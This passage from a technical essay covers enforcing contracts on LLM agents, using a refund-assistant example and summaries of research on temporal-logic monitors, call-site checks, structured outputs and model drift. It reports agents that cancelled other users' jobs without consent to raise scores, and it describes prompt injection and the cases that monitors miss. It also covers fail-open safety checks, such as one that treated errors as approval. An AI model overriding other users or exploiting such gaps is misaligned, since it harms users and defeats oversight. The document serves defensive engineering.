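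Good group results can also hide violations. In the token-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, according to a Claude model that judged the records. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. If users may not cancel or shrink each other's jobs, the software has to block such calls, because the group's score will not reveal them.

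### Constraints on a history

Many constraints concern the order of actions. A refund is fine after somebody has checked the shop's policy and wrong before that, although the call looks the same in both cases. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a system that checks such rules as an agent calls its tools. It writes them in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "now or later", X means "at the next action" and U means "until". For the refund assistant, the rules could look like this:

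| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| No refund before a policy check | (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund |
| At most two refunds in a session | G (number of refunds ≤ 2) |
| No single refund above €60 | G (refund → amount ≤ 60) |
| A confirmation follows every refund | G (refund → F confirm) |

The first formula means that either no refund happens until a check has happened, or no refund ever happens. Without the second half, a session that ended with neither a check nor a refund would break the rule.

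After every action, a program checks each contract's assumption and guarantee and gives one of three verdicts:

- IDLE means that the assumption has failed for good, so the guarantee no longer binds the agent.
- FAIL means that the guarantee has failed for good and the assumption has not.
- ACTIVE means that neither has failed for good.

Suppose the assumption is that the policy service supplies valid approvals, and the guarantee combines the first and last rules in the table. A session could go as follows:

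| Event | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The assistant looks up the order | ACTIVE |
| It proposes a refund without a policy check | FAIL, so the monitor blocks the call and removes it from the history |
| It checks the policy | ACTIVE |
| It refunds €40 | ACTIVE, with a confirmation outstanding |
| The session ends without a confirmation | FAIL |

If the policy service had returned an invalid approval, the verdict would have been IDLE, and the shop would have known to look for the fault in the service. ACTIVE is a weak verdict because it covers both a session with nothing left to do and one with a confirmation outstanding. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of any outstanding obligations before a session ends.

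Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on customer-service tasks from seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Each task comes with a written procedure that either permits or forbids the customer's request. All four methods in the table used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
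| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent had an advantage because its contracts came from the same procedures the benchmark uses to decide which tasks are forbidden. The experiment shows that code enforces known rules better than a model does, but it did not measure how many rules a shop would forget to write down.

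Xiao and colleagues also ran the same contracts over 5,435 recorded violations by various models, and the contracts caught about 75%. The contracts caught 55% of 95 violations by the model used in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts do not cover, but this does not explain why the contracts did much better in the live test.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page that the agent reads. In a test across 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the rate of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. The contracts blocked actions whose target came from untrusted text and was not among the task's legitimate targets. But the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which would not be available in real use.

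Contracts can also reveal broken rules behind a good result, but a count of violations means little until someone has decided which rules matter. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the field. It completed no task on all four without breaking a rule. This overstates the problem, because nearly all the successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it completed 59% of retail tasks, 26% of airline tasks and 19% of telecoms tasks on all four attempts without a violation.

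Rules can also conflict. Xiao and colleagues look for conflicts by testing whether any possible session satisfies every assumption and guarantee at once. That test can miss important conflicts. Suppose one rule requires the action after a refund to be a confirmation, and another requires it to be a log entry. The agent can take only one action at a time, so together the rules forbid every refund. But a session without refunds satisfies both rules, so the test finds no conflict. The shop would find it by also requiring the session to contain at least one refund.

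ContrAgent would not prevent the double refund either, because it keeps separate counts for each session. The e-mail and chat sessions each contain one €60 refund, and both obey all four rules. The monitor could read the order's total from a shared table, but unless checking the total and recording the payment were a single atomic operation, both sessions could again read zero. Temporal rules suit the order of actions within a session, but the database should enforce limits on totals that several sessions can change.

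### Hard constraints, soft constraints and meaning

A database constraint is hard, since the database rejects any transaction that would break it. A soft constraint may be broken temporarily or with some penalty, as in Bhardwaj's contracts. The shop can make a constraint hard only if a program can evaluate it before the action takes effect and if refusing the action is acceptable. The refund limit meets both conditions because the program only has to add and compare, and the shop can send a refused refund to a person. A hard constraint also needs code to enforce it, since a model can fail to follow a rule in its prompt.

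Hard constraints can be impossible to satisfy together. If a hospital made both sepsis goals hard constraints, it would have to reject every program. Someone has to rank the goals, for example by making the 95% catch rate hard and the cost soft. Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately left that choice to the agents, and on the sepsis task, teams generally gave more weight to cost than single agents did.

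Constraints that depend on what something means are the hardest to enforce. The shop does not want to pay twice for the same fault, but a limit on the total would still allow the two €20 refunds for one leaking kettle. The shop could add a key constraint that allows one refund for each combination of order and fault. The database would enforce this constraint, but only on the fault labels that the reading model chose. If a customer reports one leak by e-mail and again in the chat, and the model records "leaking" the first time and "cracked" the second, the shop pays twice. The database would also reject a legitimate claim if the kettle's lid leaked in March and its base in June, and the model gave both faults the same label.

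ContrAgent has the same limit. Of the prompt injections it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some, for example, only changed the text of the agent's reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call with values that were legitimate in themselves. A formula over tool calls cannot distinguish such cases from normal work.

The shop can replace a condition about meaning with a stricter one that a program can check by counting. It could allow one automatic refund per order and send every later claim on that order to a person, who can read both messages and judge whether they describe the same leak. Staff would then handle some claims that the assistant could have paid correctly. The rule would still fail if the reading model assigned the second complaint to the customer's toaster order, which has had no refund yet.

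## Enforcing contracts around language model calls

Hoare could prove what the division program does because its text determines its behaviour. If a programmer replaces the loop with a request to a language model to divide 17 by 5, the model will almost certainly reply with quotient 3 and remainder 2, but nothing in the program guarantees it. The model may answer differently on another run, and text from outside may change what it does. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the postcondition of a model call "never holds by construction". It holds only where the surrounding program checks the reply.

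For division, the program can check that x = r + y × q and r < y, and reject any reply that fails. Even this check is incomplete, because a quotient of 4 and a remainder of −3 pass it. Hoare worked only with non-negative numbers, so he did not need to exclude negative ones, but a model can return a negative number. Anyone who moves logic into a model call therefore has to write down conditions that the old code met without stating them.

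Weng and colleagues use the term call site for a place in a program that sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. The refund assistant has two call sites, one for each model. At each one, preconditions limit when the program may call the model and with what input, prompt constraints shape the request, and postconditions limit which replies the program accepts.

### Three levels of assurance

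Weng and colleagues also rank constraints by how firmly the program holds them. Take the rule that a refund may not exceed what is left to refund on the order:

| Assurance level | How the shop enforces the cap | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt tells the decision model never to propose more than the balance | A model error, or a customer's message that overrides the instruction |
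| Code-checked | The program compares the proposal with the balance and refuses a larger amount | A bug in the check |
| Capability-bound | The model can only choose a quarter, half or all of the balance, and the program works out the amount | Nothing that the model writes |

According to Weng and colleagues, a capability-bound constraint never fails. That is true of failures caused by the model, but the program could still miscalculate the balance, or two runs could act on the same balance at once.

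The highest level can also rule out valid outputs. A model that can choose only a quarter, half or all of the balance cannot refund €10 on a €60 kettle. A code check would allow that refund and still stop one of €70, so it is probably the better choice. Other constraints, such as an instruction to reason carefully, have to stay in the prompt because no program can test whether the model complied.

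### What 496 call sites check

Reading a program shows which checks it contains, but a missing check leaves no trace. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a second contract to compare with the code. They studied 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. Four agents, all running GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the contract analysis in separate sessions:

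1. The first read each call site in its surroundings and described what it has to achieve, leaving out how the code does it.
2. The second saw only this description and derived the expected contract. It could include a constraint only if it could name a failure that would otherwise occur, if the constraint would reject no legitimate reply, and if the other constraints did not already imply it.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints that the program enforces.
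4. The fourth compared the two lists.

Three of the study's authors reviewed the results and made 17,428 judgments in all. They reviewed the expected contracts without access to the code.

The 496 sites produce 917 outputs, since one reply can contain several results with different uses. Of these outputs, 48% determine what the program does next (control flow) or run as code (execution), and 73% of those take effect without a person seeing them first.

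The programs fail to meet 63% of the expected constraints, even though 82% of call sites have code checks both before and after the call. Only 5.3% of sites satisfy their whole contract, and the median site satisfies a third of it.

Weng and colleagues call the distance between 82% and 5.3% their central result, but the two figures apply very different standards. One check on each side of the call is enough for the first, while a single shortfall rules a site out of the second. If a site had four expected constraints and met each with a probability of 37%, independently of the others, it would meet all four only 2% of the time. The 63% is more informative, and it breaks down as follows:

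| Verdict | Share of expected constraints | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | 39% | The program checks only some values, conditions or paths |
| Missing | 15% | Nothing in the program corresponds to the constraint |
| Conflicting | 5% | The program permits what the constraint forbids |
| Misplaced | 4% | The program enforces the constraint too late or too weakly |

So for about two thirds of the unmet constraints, somebody had thought of the problem and written part of a check.

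Postconditions are unmet most often, at 72%, even though programs use code to enforce 97% of their own constraints on replies. That code mostly extracts the usable part of a reply or retries after an error. Weng and colleagues found 557 constraints of the first kind and 479 of the second, but only 114 that compare a value with an allowed list or range.

For 67% of the constraints, the programs only ask the model in the prompt to comply. These include 268 constraints on form across 27 systems, such as a maximum length for a list, that would be easy to check. Only a quarter of the expected constraints that call for a capability boundary have one. Developers protect outputs that steer the program only slightly better than other outputs, with 61% of constraints unmet at call sites with such outputs and 66% elsewhere.

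### Form without meaning, and approval by default

Ten patterns cover 99% of the gaps. The six commonest account for 80%, and each could easily occur in the refund assistant:

| Pattern | Gaps | How it could look in the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input | 330 | The program sends the reading model an empty message |
| Unchecked content | 253 | The program accepts a well-formed order number that belongs to another customer |
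| Partly checked format | 249 | The program confirms that the reply contains an order number but not that it contains a fault |
| Underspecified prompt | 242 | The prompt does not tell the decision model to give amounts in cents |
| Approval on failure | 146 | The approval service does not respond, and the program pays |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | The program carries out an action that it never offered the model |

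Format checks are popular because they are the same for every application. Any programmer can test whether a reply parses, and the program would crash without that test. Testing whether an order belongs to the customer requires knowledge of the particular shop, and a program without that test can refund the wrong person without crashing.

A check fails open if the program continues when the check is inconclusive, and fails closed if the program stops. Weng and colleagues found a check that fails open in STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles. STORM prompts a model to say whether a topic is appropriate, starting with "Yes" or "No", but the code tests only whether the reply starts with "No". It treats any other reply as approval, including one that starts with a lowercase "no".

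An optional safety check in Gemini CLI, a programming agent, had a more serious version of this fault. The check uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy, and the code treated an empty reply, an unreadable reply or a failed request as permission. Two further guards would have stopped the action if the check had crashed, but they did not trigger because the check returned an approval when it failed.

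A refund check should fail closed, since a customer can wait for a person to review the case. During an outage, staff will have to review every refund. Programmers may choose to fail open to avoid this, because an assistant that keeps working attracts fewer complaints than one that stops.

### Which gaps do harm

Weng and colleagues traced each gap to the code that uses the reply and judged 17% of the gaps exploitable in principle. This figure covers only security, and excludes gaps whose only effect would be a failed run or a worse result. An unfair refund amount would probably be excluded too, so a shop would have reason to close more than 17% of the gaps.

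In many of the exploitable cases, the missing constraint was irrelevant to the harm. Enforcing the constraint would have blocked or limited the harm for 114 gaps, which represent 60 separate mechanisms. Of these, 38 occurred in tests. The tests used one substitute model, so they show that a mechanism can occur but not how often it would with a system's usual model. A model's own mistake could trigger 22 of the 60 mechanisms without an attacker.

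Checks in the program rarely prevented a mechanism from occurring. In 15 of the 22 cases where one did not occur, the model or its supplier's safety filter refused to produce the harmful value. The shop cannot rely on such refusals, because they may disappear when the supplier replaces the model.

The researchers then wrote a small patch for each of the 38 mechanisms to enforce the missing constraint in code. The patches stopped all 38 original cases but closed only 23 mechanisms completely. Most of the others needed a judgement about meaning, or stronger isolation than a patch could add.

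### Who says what the contract should be?

The 63% figure depends on what the contracts should contain, and a language model derived those contracts. Weng and colleagues accept that other analysts might have chosen slightly different constraints, but reply that every constraint had to prevent a concrete failure and that two reviewers, judging separately, agreed closely on whether the constraints were justified.

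They also consider whether the first agent, which saw the code, let the programmers' choices influence its descriptions. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, and excluding them changes the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The 15% of expected constraints with no counterpart in the code can hardly have been copied from it.

This reply deals well with copying, which would have made the programs look better than they are. A greater worry is that the expected contracts are too demanding, which would make the programs look worse. The reviewers' agreement does not settle this, because they all co-wrote the study and the developers of the 40 systems took no part. All four agents also ran on the same model, so they may have made the same mistakes. The 38 mechanisms that occurred in tests are firmer evidence than the 63%, because they do not depend on anyone's view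 of what a contract should contain.

### Structured outputs

Only 19 of the 40 systems use structured output, a feature that lets suppliers guarantee the form of a reply. The developer supplies a schema that lists the reply's fields and their types. The supplier's software compiles the schema into a grammar and, each time the model picks a token, excludes any that would break the grammar. If the schema requires a whole number of cents, the model cannot write "forty euros". This technique, called constrained decoding, is an exception to the rule that nothing about a reply is guaranteed by construction, though the guarantee comes from ordinary code that restricts the model.

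The guarantee has exceptions. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) lists refusals and replies that break off early. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current documentation for Claude, adds differences in capitalisation. If the list of permitted faults includes "Lid leaking", Claude may return "Lid Leaking", and a repeated claim could then get past the shop's rule of one refund for each combination of order and fault. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalisation when comparing such values.

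A schema can set a maximum for a number, such as the refund cap, but neither Anthropic nor AWS, which offers models through its Bedrock service, enforces it during decoding. Most of Anthropic's programming tools move the maximum from the schema to the field's description, where the model can read it. Some of these tools then check the reply against the original limit, which makes the cap code-checked. In the rest, the same schema leaves the cap prompt-only.

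Google's *Structured outputs* lists maximums as a supported feature. It also warns that the model ignores any part of a schema that Google does not support, so a programmer could believe that a limit is in force when it isn't. Even with a supported maximum, the shop would need a new schema for each request because every order has its own balance, and Anthropic warns of a delay the first time it compiles a schema. Comparing two numbers in the shop's own code is simpler.

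Google also tells developers to validate every reply in their own code, because well-formed JSON, the usual format for such replies, may contain wrong values. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much constrained decoding, which guarantees a reply's format, helps when models call tools. Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and constrained decoding did not change how many were correct. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. It turned many malformed calls into well-formed but wrong ones, which are harder to notice.

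*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into a schema. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.3% of its replies but got every field right in only 46.9%. The best model filled in 83.0% of fields correctly from ordinary text and 23.7% from meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning where they could. They also work for a company whose own model is in the ranking. Even so, these models clearly follow a schema much more reliably than they fill it in correctly.

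### What checking costs

A check written in code takes very little computation to run. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that turns a written policy into code that approves or blocks each tool call, much as ContrAgent does for rules about the order of actions. In simulated airline customer service, each decision took about 3 microseconds. A language model doing the same job needed 347 extra calls over 250 conversations, and the agents completed about as many tasks with either method. Preparing the code took 40 model calls, which the developer has to repeat only when the policy changes.

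When a model does the checking, customers notice the delay. In tests of *PolicyGuard* (2026), the median wait for an approved action was 7.9 seconds, and using a smaller model cut it to 2.6 seconds. The added expense matters less, since with GPT-5.4 the checks raised the cost of 200 simulated conversations from $10.83 to $13.08.

Developers also have to decide which rules code can check and which need a model's judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) points out that if code checks a rule that needs judgement, the program silently misses violations, whereas if a model checks a rule that code could settle, the program makes an unnecessary model call every time.

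Wrongly refusing valid replies can be a bigger drawback than the overhead of running the checks. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that examines an agent's shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also refused 10.0% of the valid ones. If 5 commands in 100 are invalid, the program will refuse about 5 invalid commands and 9 or 10 valid ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals will be mistakes. All the wrong refusals came from the part of the program that looks up each command's options in help texts, which are sometimes incomplete. The other parts refused no valid commands but caught only half of the invalid ones.

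As errors become rarer, a larger share of refusals are mistaken. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares tools for detecting invented references in academic papers and finds that checking with a language model is worthwhile only where such references are common or a person reviews what the model flags. The refund assistant meets the second condition because refused cases go to staff anyway.

Wrong refusals add up when a reply must pass several checks. If each of three independent checks wrongly refuses 10% of good replies, only 73% of good replies get through, and the program has to call the model again for the rest. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically. Stopping at the first refusal avoids running the remaining checks, but the program has still wasted the call that produced the reply.

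### Measuring the checker

A checker can therefore accept a bad reply (a false accept) or reject a good one (a false reject). Its developer needs to know the rate of each error, because either rate alone can mislead. A checker that rejects every reply, for example, has no false accepts. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checkers written by language models, and some of them reject every case.

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested their own checkers, which decide whether an agent has finished a task. Their catalogue has 69 tasks, each with a checker. They took work that a checker had rightly accepted, damaged it in a known way and ran the checker again. They found 47 faulty checkers or faulty behaviours in code that had passed review, and in 34 of these cases the checker accepted bad work.

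Many of these checks passed when there was nothing to check. One checker required an account book to balance and every transaction in it to have a category. An empty book meets both conditions, so an agent could finish the task by deleting all the transactions. The prompt told the agent not to do this, but nothing enforced that instruction. The refund assistant would have the same fault if its check were "every order in the reply belongs to the customer", because a reply that names no order would pass.

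Bhardwaj and colleagues describe another fault in which a check relies on the component it is meant to check. Suppose the decision model returns an amount together with a field called `within_limit`. If the program reads that field instead of comparing the amount with the balance, the model decides the result of the check.

After repairs, the checkers accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not trust this result. They had used the same kinds of damage to find the faults, so it showed only that those kinds of damage no longer exposed any. Without changing the checkers again, they tried a new kind of damage that kept a document's structure but removed its content. The checkers accepted 14 of 60 damaged documents, or 23.3%. One checker passed a data-processing agreement that had all the required headings but no text under them.

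These rates describe one catalogue, whose developers also designed the tests, and other checkers may do better or worse. But the method would suit the shop. It could alter refunds that staff have approved, by changing the order number, raising the amount above the balance or deleting the fault, and count how many altered refunds its checks let through. It should hold back some kinds of alteration until the checks are final.

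The shop might also add a model as a second checker and pay only if both the code and the model approve. Although the model can add false rejects, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that it can never increase the rate of false accepts, however bad it is, because the code still has to approve every reply.

That proof covers a single reply, but many programs ask again after a refusal. Suppose 90 of every 100 replies are right, and the code accepts all of those and 1 of the 10 wrong ones, so about 1.1% of accepted replies are wrong. If a model is added as a second checker and refuses half of the right replies but none of the wrong ones, 1 wrong reply passes for every 45 right ones, and the share of wrong ones rises to about 2.2%. In a program that keeps asking until a reply passes, the extra checker therefore doubles the rate of wrong refunds. Sending refused cases to a person instead of asking again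 avoids this.

It also lets the shop measure its rate of mistaken refusals without extra sampling, because the staff who handle refused cases can count the mistakes. To find false accepts, the shop has to sample the accepted cases, which nobody otherwise reviews.

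## Components that others supply and change

The shop's figures for false accepts and mistaken refusals describe the models used in the test. If the shop rents those models, the supplier can replace either one, and the figures may then be wrong. Szyperski's definition of a component assumes that third parties will supply it. But a hosted model runs on the supplier's computers and can change overnight, unlike a library installed in 1996, which stayed the same until somebody replaced it.

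A designer can lack control over such a component in four ways, and each needs something different from a contract.

| The shop cannot | How this happens with a hosted model | What a contract can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the component | The supplier keeps the weights, hidden instructions and filters secret | Describe behaviour at the interface, which the shop can test |
| Change it | Only the supplier can repair the model | Define checks and fallbacks in the shop's own code |
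| Stop it changing | The supplier puts a new model behind an old name, or retires a version | Name the tested version and the tests that a replacement must pass |
| Oblige its maker to keep a promise | The sales terms offer no useful remedy | Limit what depends on the promise, and specify what happens if it fails |

Contracts are meant to let people use a component without inspecting it, so secrecy alone should do little harm. A shop that cannot repair a model can still repair the code around it, such as a seam contract, which the shop controls whatever the supplier does.

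The shop could also download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on its own machines. It could then retrain the model, and nobody else could alter it. If the shop rented the same model from a hosting company instead, that company could change it.

### How hosted models change

The best-known evidence comes from older models. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would achieve. The weaker GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

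The prompt told the models to think step by step, which raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March. In June the instruction made almost no difference, because GPT-4 skipped the steps and replied in four characters on average. Losing this benefit accounts for about three quarters of the drop in accuracy. A prompt that works on one version may not help on the next, so the shop has to test its prompts and models together.

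These were openly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, and callers could choose between them. A change is harder to deal with when the model's name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that DeepSeek's model name `deepseek-chat` had referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek documented those releases, but a program that used the name received each new model without any change to its own code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

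Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap way to detect such changes. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a probability for every possible token, and some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and asked for one token in reply. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they compared averages over 24 requests and flagged only jumps far outside a model's usual variation.

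They found 37 suspected changes, a little less than one per model per year of monitoring. None affected OpenAI's 19 models. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the changes, but they probably also made up most of the sample, since only 33 of the 189 models came directly from OpenAI or xAI. No supplier confirmed any of the changes. Two replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

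Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a small mathematics test. The method was also slightly better than that test at recognising altered models in the laboratory, though the two confidence intervals overlap widely. It works only where suppliers return probabilities, as they did for 23% of the reachable models on one large gateway. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether a change matters. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting drift from governing it. The shop could rerun its own tests on customer messages whenever the hourly check detects a change.

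### Better on average, worse on some cases

Sometimes the supplier announces an update and publishes higher scores for it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied three upgrades among OpenAI's models between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions on science, mathematics and following instructions, 50 times each, to separate real changes from chance. In all three subjects, every upgrade made the model reliably better at some questions and reliably worse at others. Where the average score rose, by up to 7.3 percentage points, the model became reliably worse at up to 8.3% of the questions. Where the average fell, the model improved on up to 10.7% of them.

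Suppose a new reading model finds the right order for 98 of the shop's 100 test messages, and the old one found it for 97. The new model may have corrected one of the old model's three errors and changed nothing else, or corrected all three and misread two messages that the old model read correctly. In the second case, if the shop's contract promised the right order for those two messages, the new model does not refine the old one.

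After a model update, the shop should rerun all its cases, including easy ones that have never failed, because it is hard to predict which will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that the cases that break are not simply the ones that were hardest for the old model. Across six pairs of open-weight models, the best predictor depended on the type of task, and combining several predictors rarely helped.

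### When the supplier retires a version

Pinning, which means asking for a dated version by its exact name, protects the shop from most updates until the supplier switches that version off. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied public code changes on GitHub that moved programs away from retired models. After correcting for changes that were not real migrations, Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date.

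There is evidence of failure for only some of these programs, though Kim's summary says that all of them had already started failing. Two people read a sample of the late migrations and classed only 40% as repairs to a working product. Most of the others were planned changes or tidying of model lists. On those figures, about a third of all migrations were late repairs. The true share may be higher, because programmers don't always mention what broke.

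Kim argues that longer notice prevents late migrations. The uncorrected figures for six retirements support this only in part:

| Retired model or service | Notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | At least a year, but Google moved the date | 47% |
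| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

A full year's notice seems to help, but there is only weak evidence that the length of notice matters between two and eight months. Replacing the Assistants API also meant rewriting code, whereas replacing a model usually means changing only its name, and this may have encouraged people to plan. Kim's regression uses thousands of code changes, but the length of notice differed only from one retirement to another, and there were only about a dozen retirements.

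In 8% of the genuine migrations, the program had hidden the failure. One program for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was no longer available. The refund assistant would hide failures in a similar way if its code returned a default refund of €20 whenever a request failed. Programs that already routed their calls through a layer supporting several suppliers migrated late about as often as the rest. A simple automatic check could compare the model names in the code with the suppliers' retirement dates and raise an alarm before a model is retired.

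Changing the model's name is often the smallest part of moving to a new one. For programs that use only prompts, the median migration added six lines, but few of the changes included a mention of tests of the new model's behaviour. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with over a dozen products that has to move to new models about every 12 months. *Prompt Migration* (2025), by the software company Tursio, reports that its first move took a couple of months and that a set of tests showing which prompts to rewrite cut this to a couple of weeks.

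### Putting the version number on the behaviour

If models come and go, the shop needs something more permanent to test them against. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, that is a versioned contract describing only behaviour, with no mention of prompts, models or tools. Each rule has a permanent identifier. A separate library of scenarios describes situations in which the rules matter. For the refund assistant, part of it could look like this:

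```
contract refund-assistant, version 2.1.0
  R01  Propose no more than is left to refund on the order
  R02  If the record of earlier refunds is unavailable,
       pass the case to staff
  R03  Never reveal one customer's details to another

scenario SCN-07, tests R02
  The record does not respond, and the customer presses
  for an immediate refund.
  Expected: no refund, and staff receive the case
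```

Scenarios, tests, access policies and logs refer to R02, but the contract never refers to them. If programmers rename the payment tool, they update the access policy but not the contract. If the shop changes its refund policy, it first issues a new version of the contract, then uses the identifiers to find which tests need attention. A retired rule keeps its identifier so that old logs still make sense.

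Replacing a retired model counts as a new release even if the shop's code stays the same. The shop lists the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools and contract in a release manifest, and runs the scenarios again before customers see the new model. If the release goes wrong, the shop can use the manifest to identify the previous combination and restore it. This isn't possible after a forced migration, because the supplier has switched the old model off, so the shop has to finish testing while both models are still available.

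The release gate applies a measure called pass^k to each scenario separately. Testers run each case k times, usually three to five, and the case passes only if every run succeeds. If the reading model has an independent 97% chance of success on every run of every case, it passes about 86% of cases with five runs (0.97⁵). A model that always fails the same 3 cases in 100 and never fails the others has the same average accuracy but passes 97% of cases, because its results don't vary between runs.

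The method requires every test case to pass for rules about safety and about when to refuse a case or hand it off. This standard is strict, but meeting it doesn't prove that violations never happen. A scenario with 20 test cases, each run five times, has 100 runs. If the assistant breaks the rule in 1% of runs, independently, it still has a 37% chance of completing all 100 without a violation.

Separate gates are necessary because an average can hide a serious failure. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* gives the example of a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% while performance on a compliance rule, such as one against leaking personal data, gets 4% worse. Suppose the shop has 200 test cases, of which 25 concern compliance. Accuracy would rise from 172 to 182 correct cases if one compliance case broke, which is 4% of the 25, and eleven other cases were fixed. A gate on the compliance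 scenario would stop this release, which a gate on the average would approve.

These figures are invented, and the paper reports no controlled experiment. A longer example, about an assistant that approves product reviews, also uses invented numbers, although its author reports seeing the same pattern repeatedly in practice. Xu and Wu's results make the danger plausible because they show real upgrades that break some answers while improving the average. They don't show how often the broken answers involve compliance, or whether teams that use these gates release fewer faults.

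The method has two more rules that suit components supplied by others. Once a failure in use has become a test case, the team may not drop it to get a release approved. A program that searches for better prompts may not change the criteria for judging whether its prompts are good enough.

### How many runs are enough?

Repeated runs cost money, and most of *Agentic Behavior Engineering* does not address how many the shop can afford. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) treats this as a statistical problem and gives one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. If the reading model must be right at least 95% of the time, 970 correct messages out of 1,000 are a pass, but 97 out of 100 are inconclusive because the confidence interval for the smaller sample extends below 95%.

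Bhardwaj estimates that a fixed test needs about 100 runs per scenario to reliably detect a drop of ten percentage points, or 5,000 runs for a suite of 50 scenarios. A sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is clear, usually needs fewer. The framework can also compare the runs' fingerprints, which are short lists of measurements such as reply length and the tools used.

Bhardwaj tried these methods with five language models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, in 7,605 runs that cost $227. Sequential testing cut the number of runs per check from 100 to 22, and the average cost from $0.287 to $0.064. But every run passed, so the test always stopped at the same early point. A model that sometimes failed would usually need more runs before the test reached a result.

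Bhardwaj claims that fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes where ordinary pass-or-fail testing had none. These changes were shifts in things like reply length, and nobody showed that they made the results worse. Bhardwaj introduced no regressions and the pass rate stayed at 100%, so pass-or-fail testing had nothing to find, and the 86% figure does not measure the share of regressions caught. Experiments with deliberate faults were still in preparation.

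Bhardwaj also reports savings of 100% from analysing stored records of earlier runs. The shop can use this analysis to check whether its current assistant has ever broken a newly written rule. But stored records can't show how a replacement model will behave, and Bhardwaj accepts that testing a new version always requires some live runs. A forced migration means testing a replacement, so the saving from sequential testing matters more to the shop than the free analysis.

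### Parts built for no particular system

Car makers had a similar problem long before language models. A supplier may develop a sensor program without knowing which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down the safety requirements and surroundings it assumes, and designs the part for them. The company that puts the part into a vehicle then has to check whether those assumptions are true for that vehicle.

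In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate explain why so much of the work falls to the second company. A program that estimates how much fuel a lorry has left, for example, has no mass or energy and cannot hurt anyone by itself. But a wrong estimate can lead to harm if the lorry runs out of fuel and the driver loses control when the engine stops. Only somebody who knows the whole vehicle can trace that sequence, so the contract for a general-purpose part can contain only guesses about what future systems will need.

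Graydon and Bate argue that a part can be unsafe even where its stated assumptions hold, because developers don't notice, and so can't list, everything their software relies on. They give the Ariane 5 disaster as an example.

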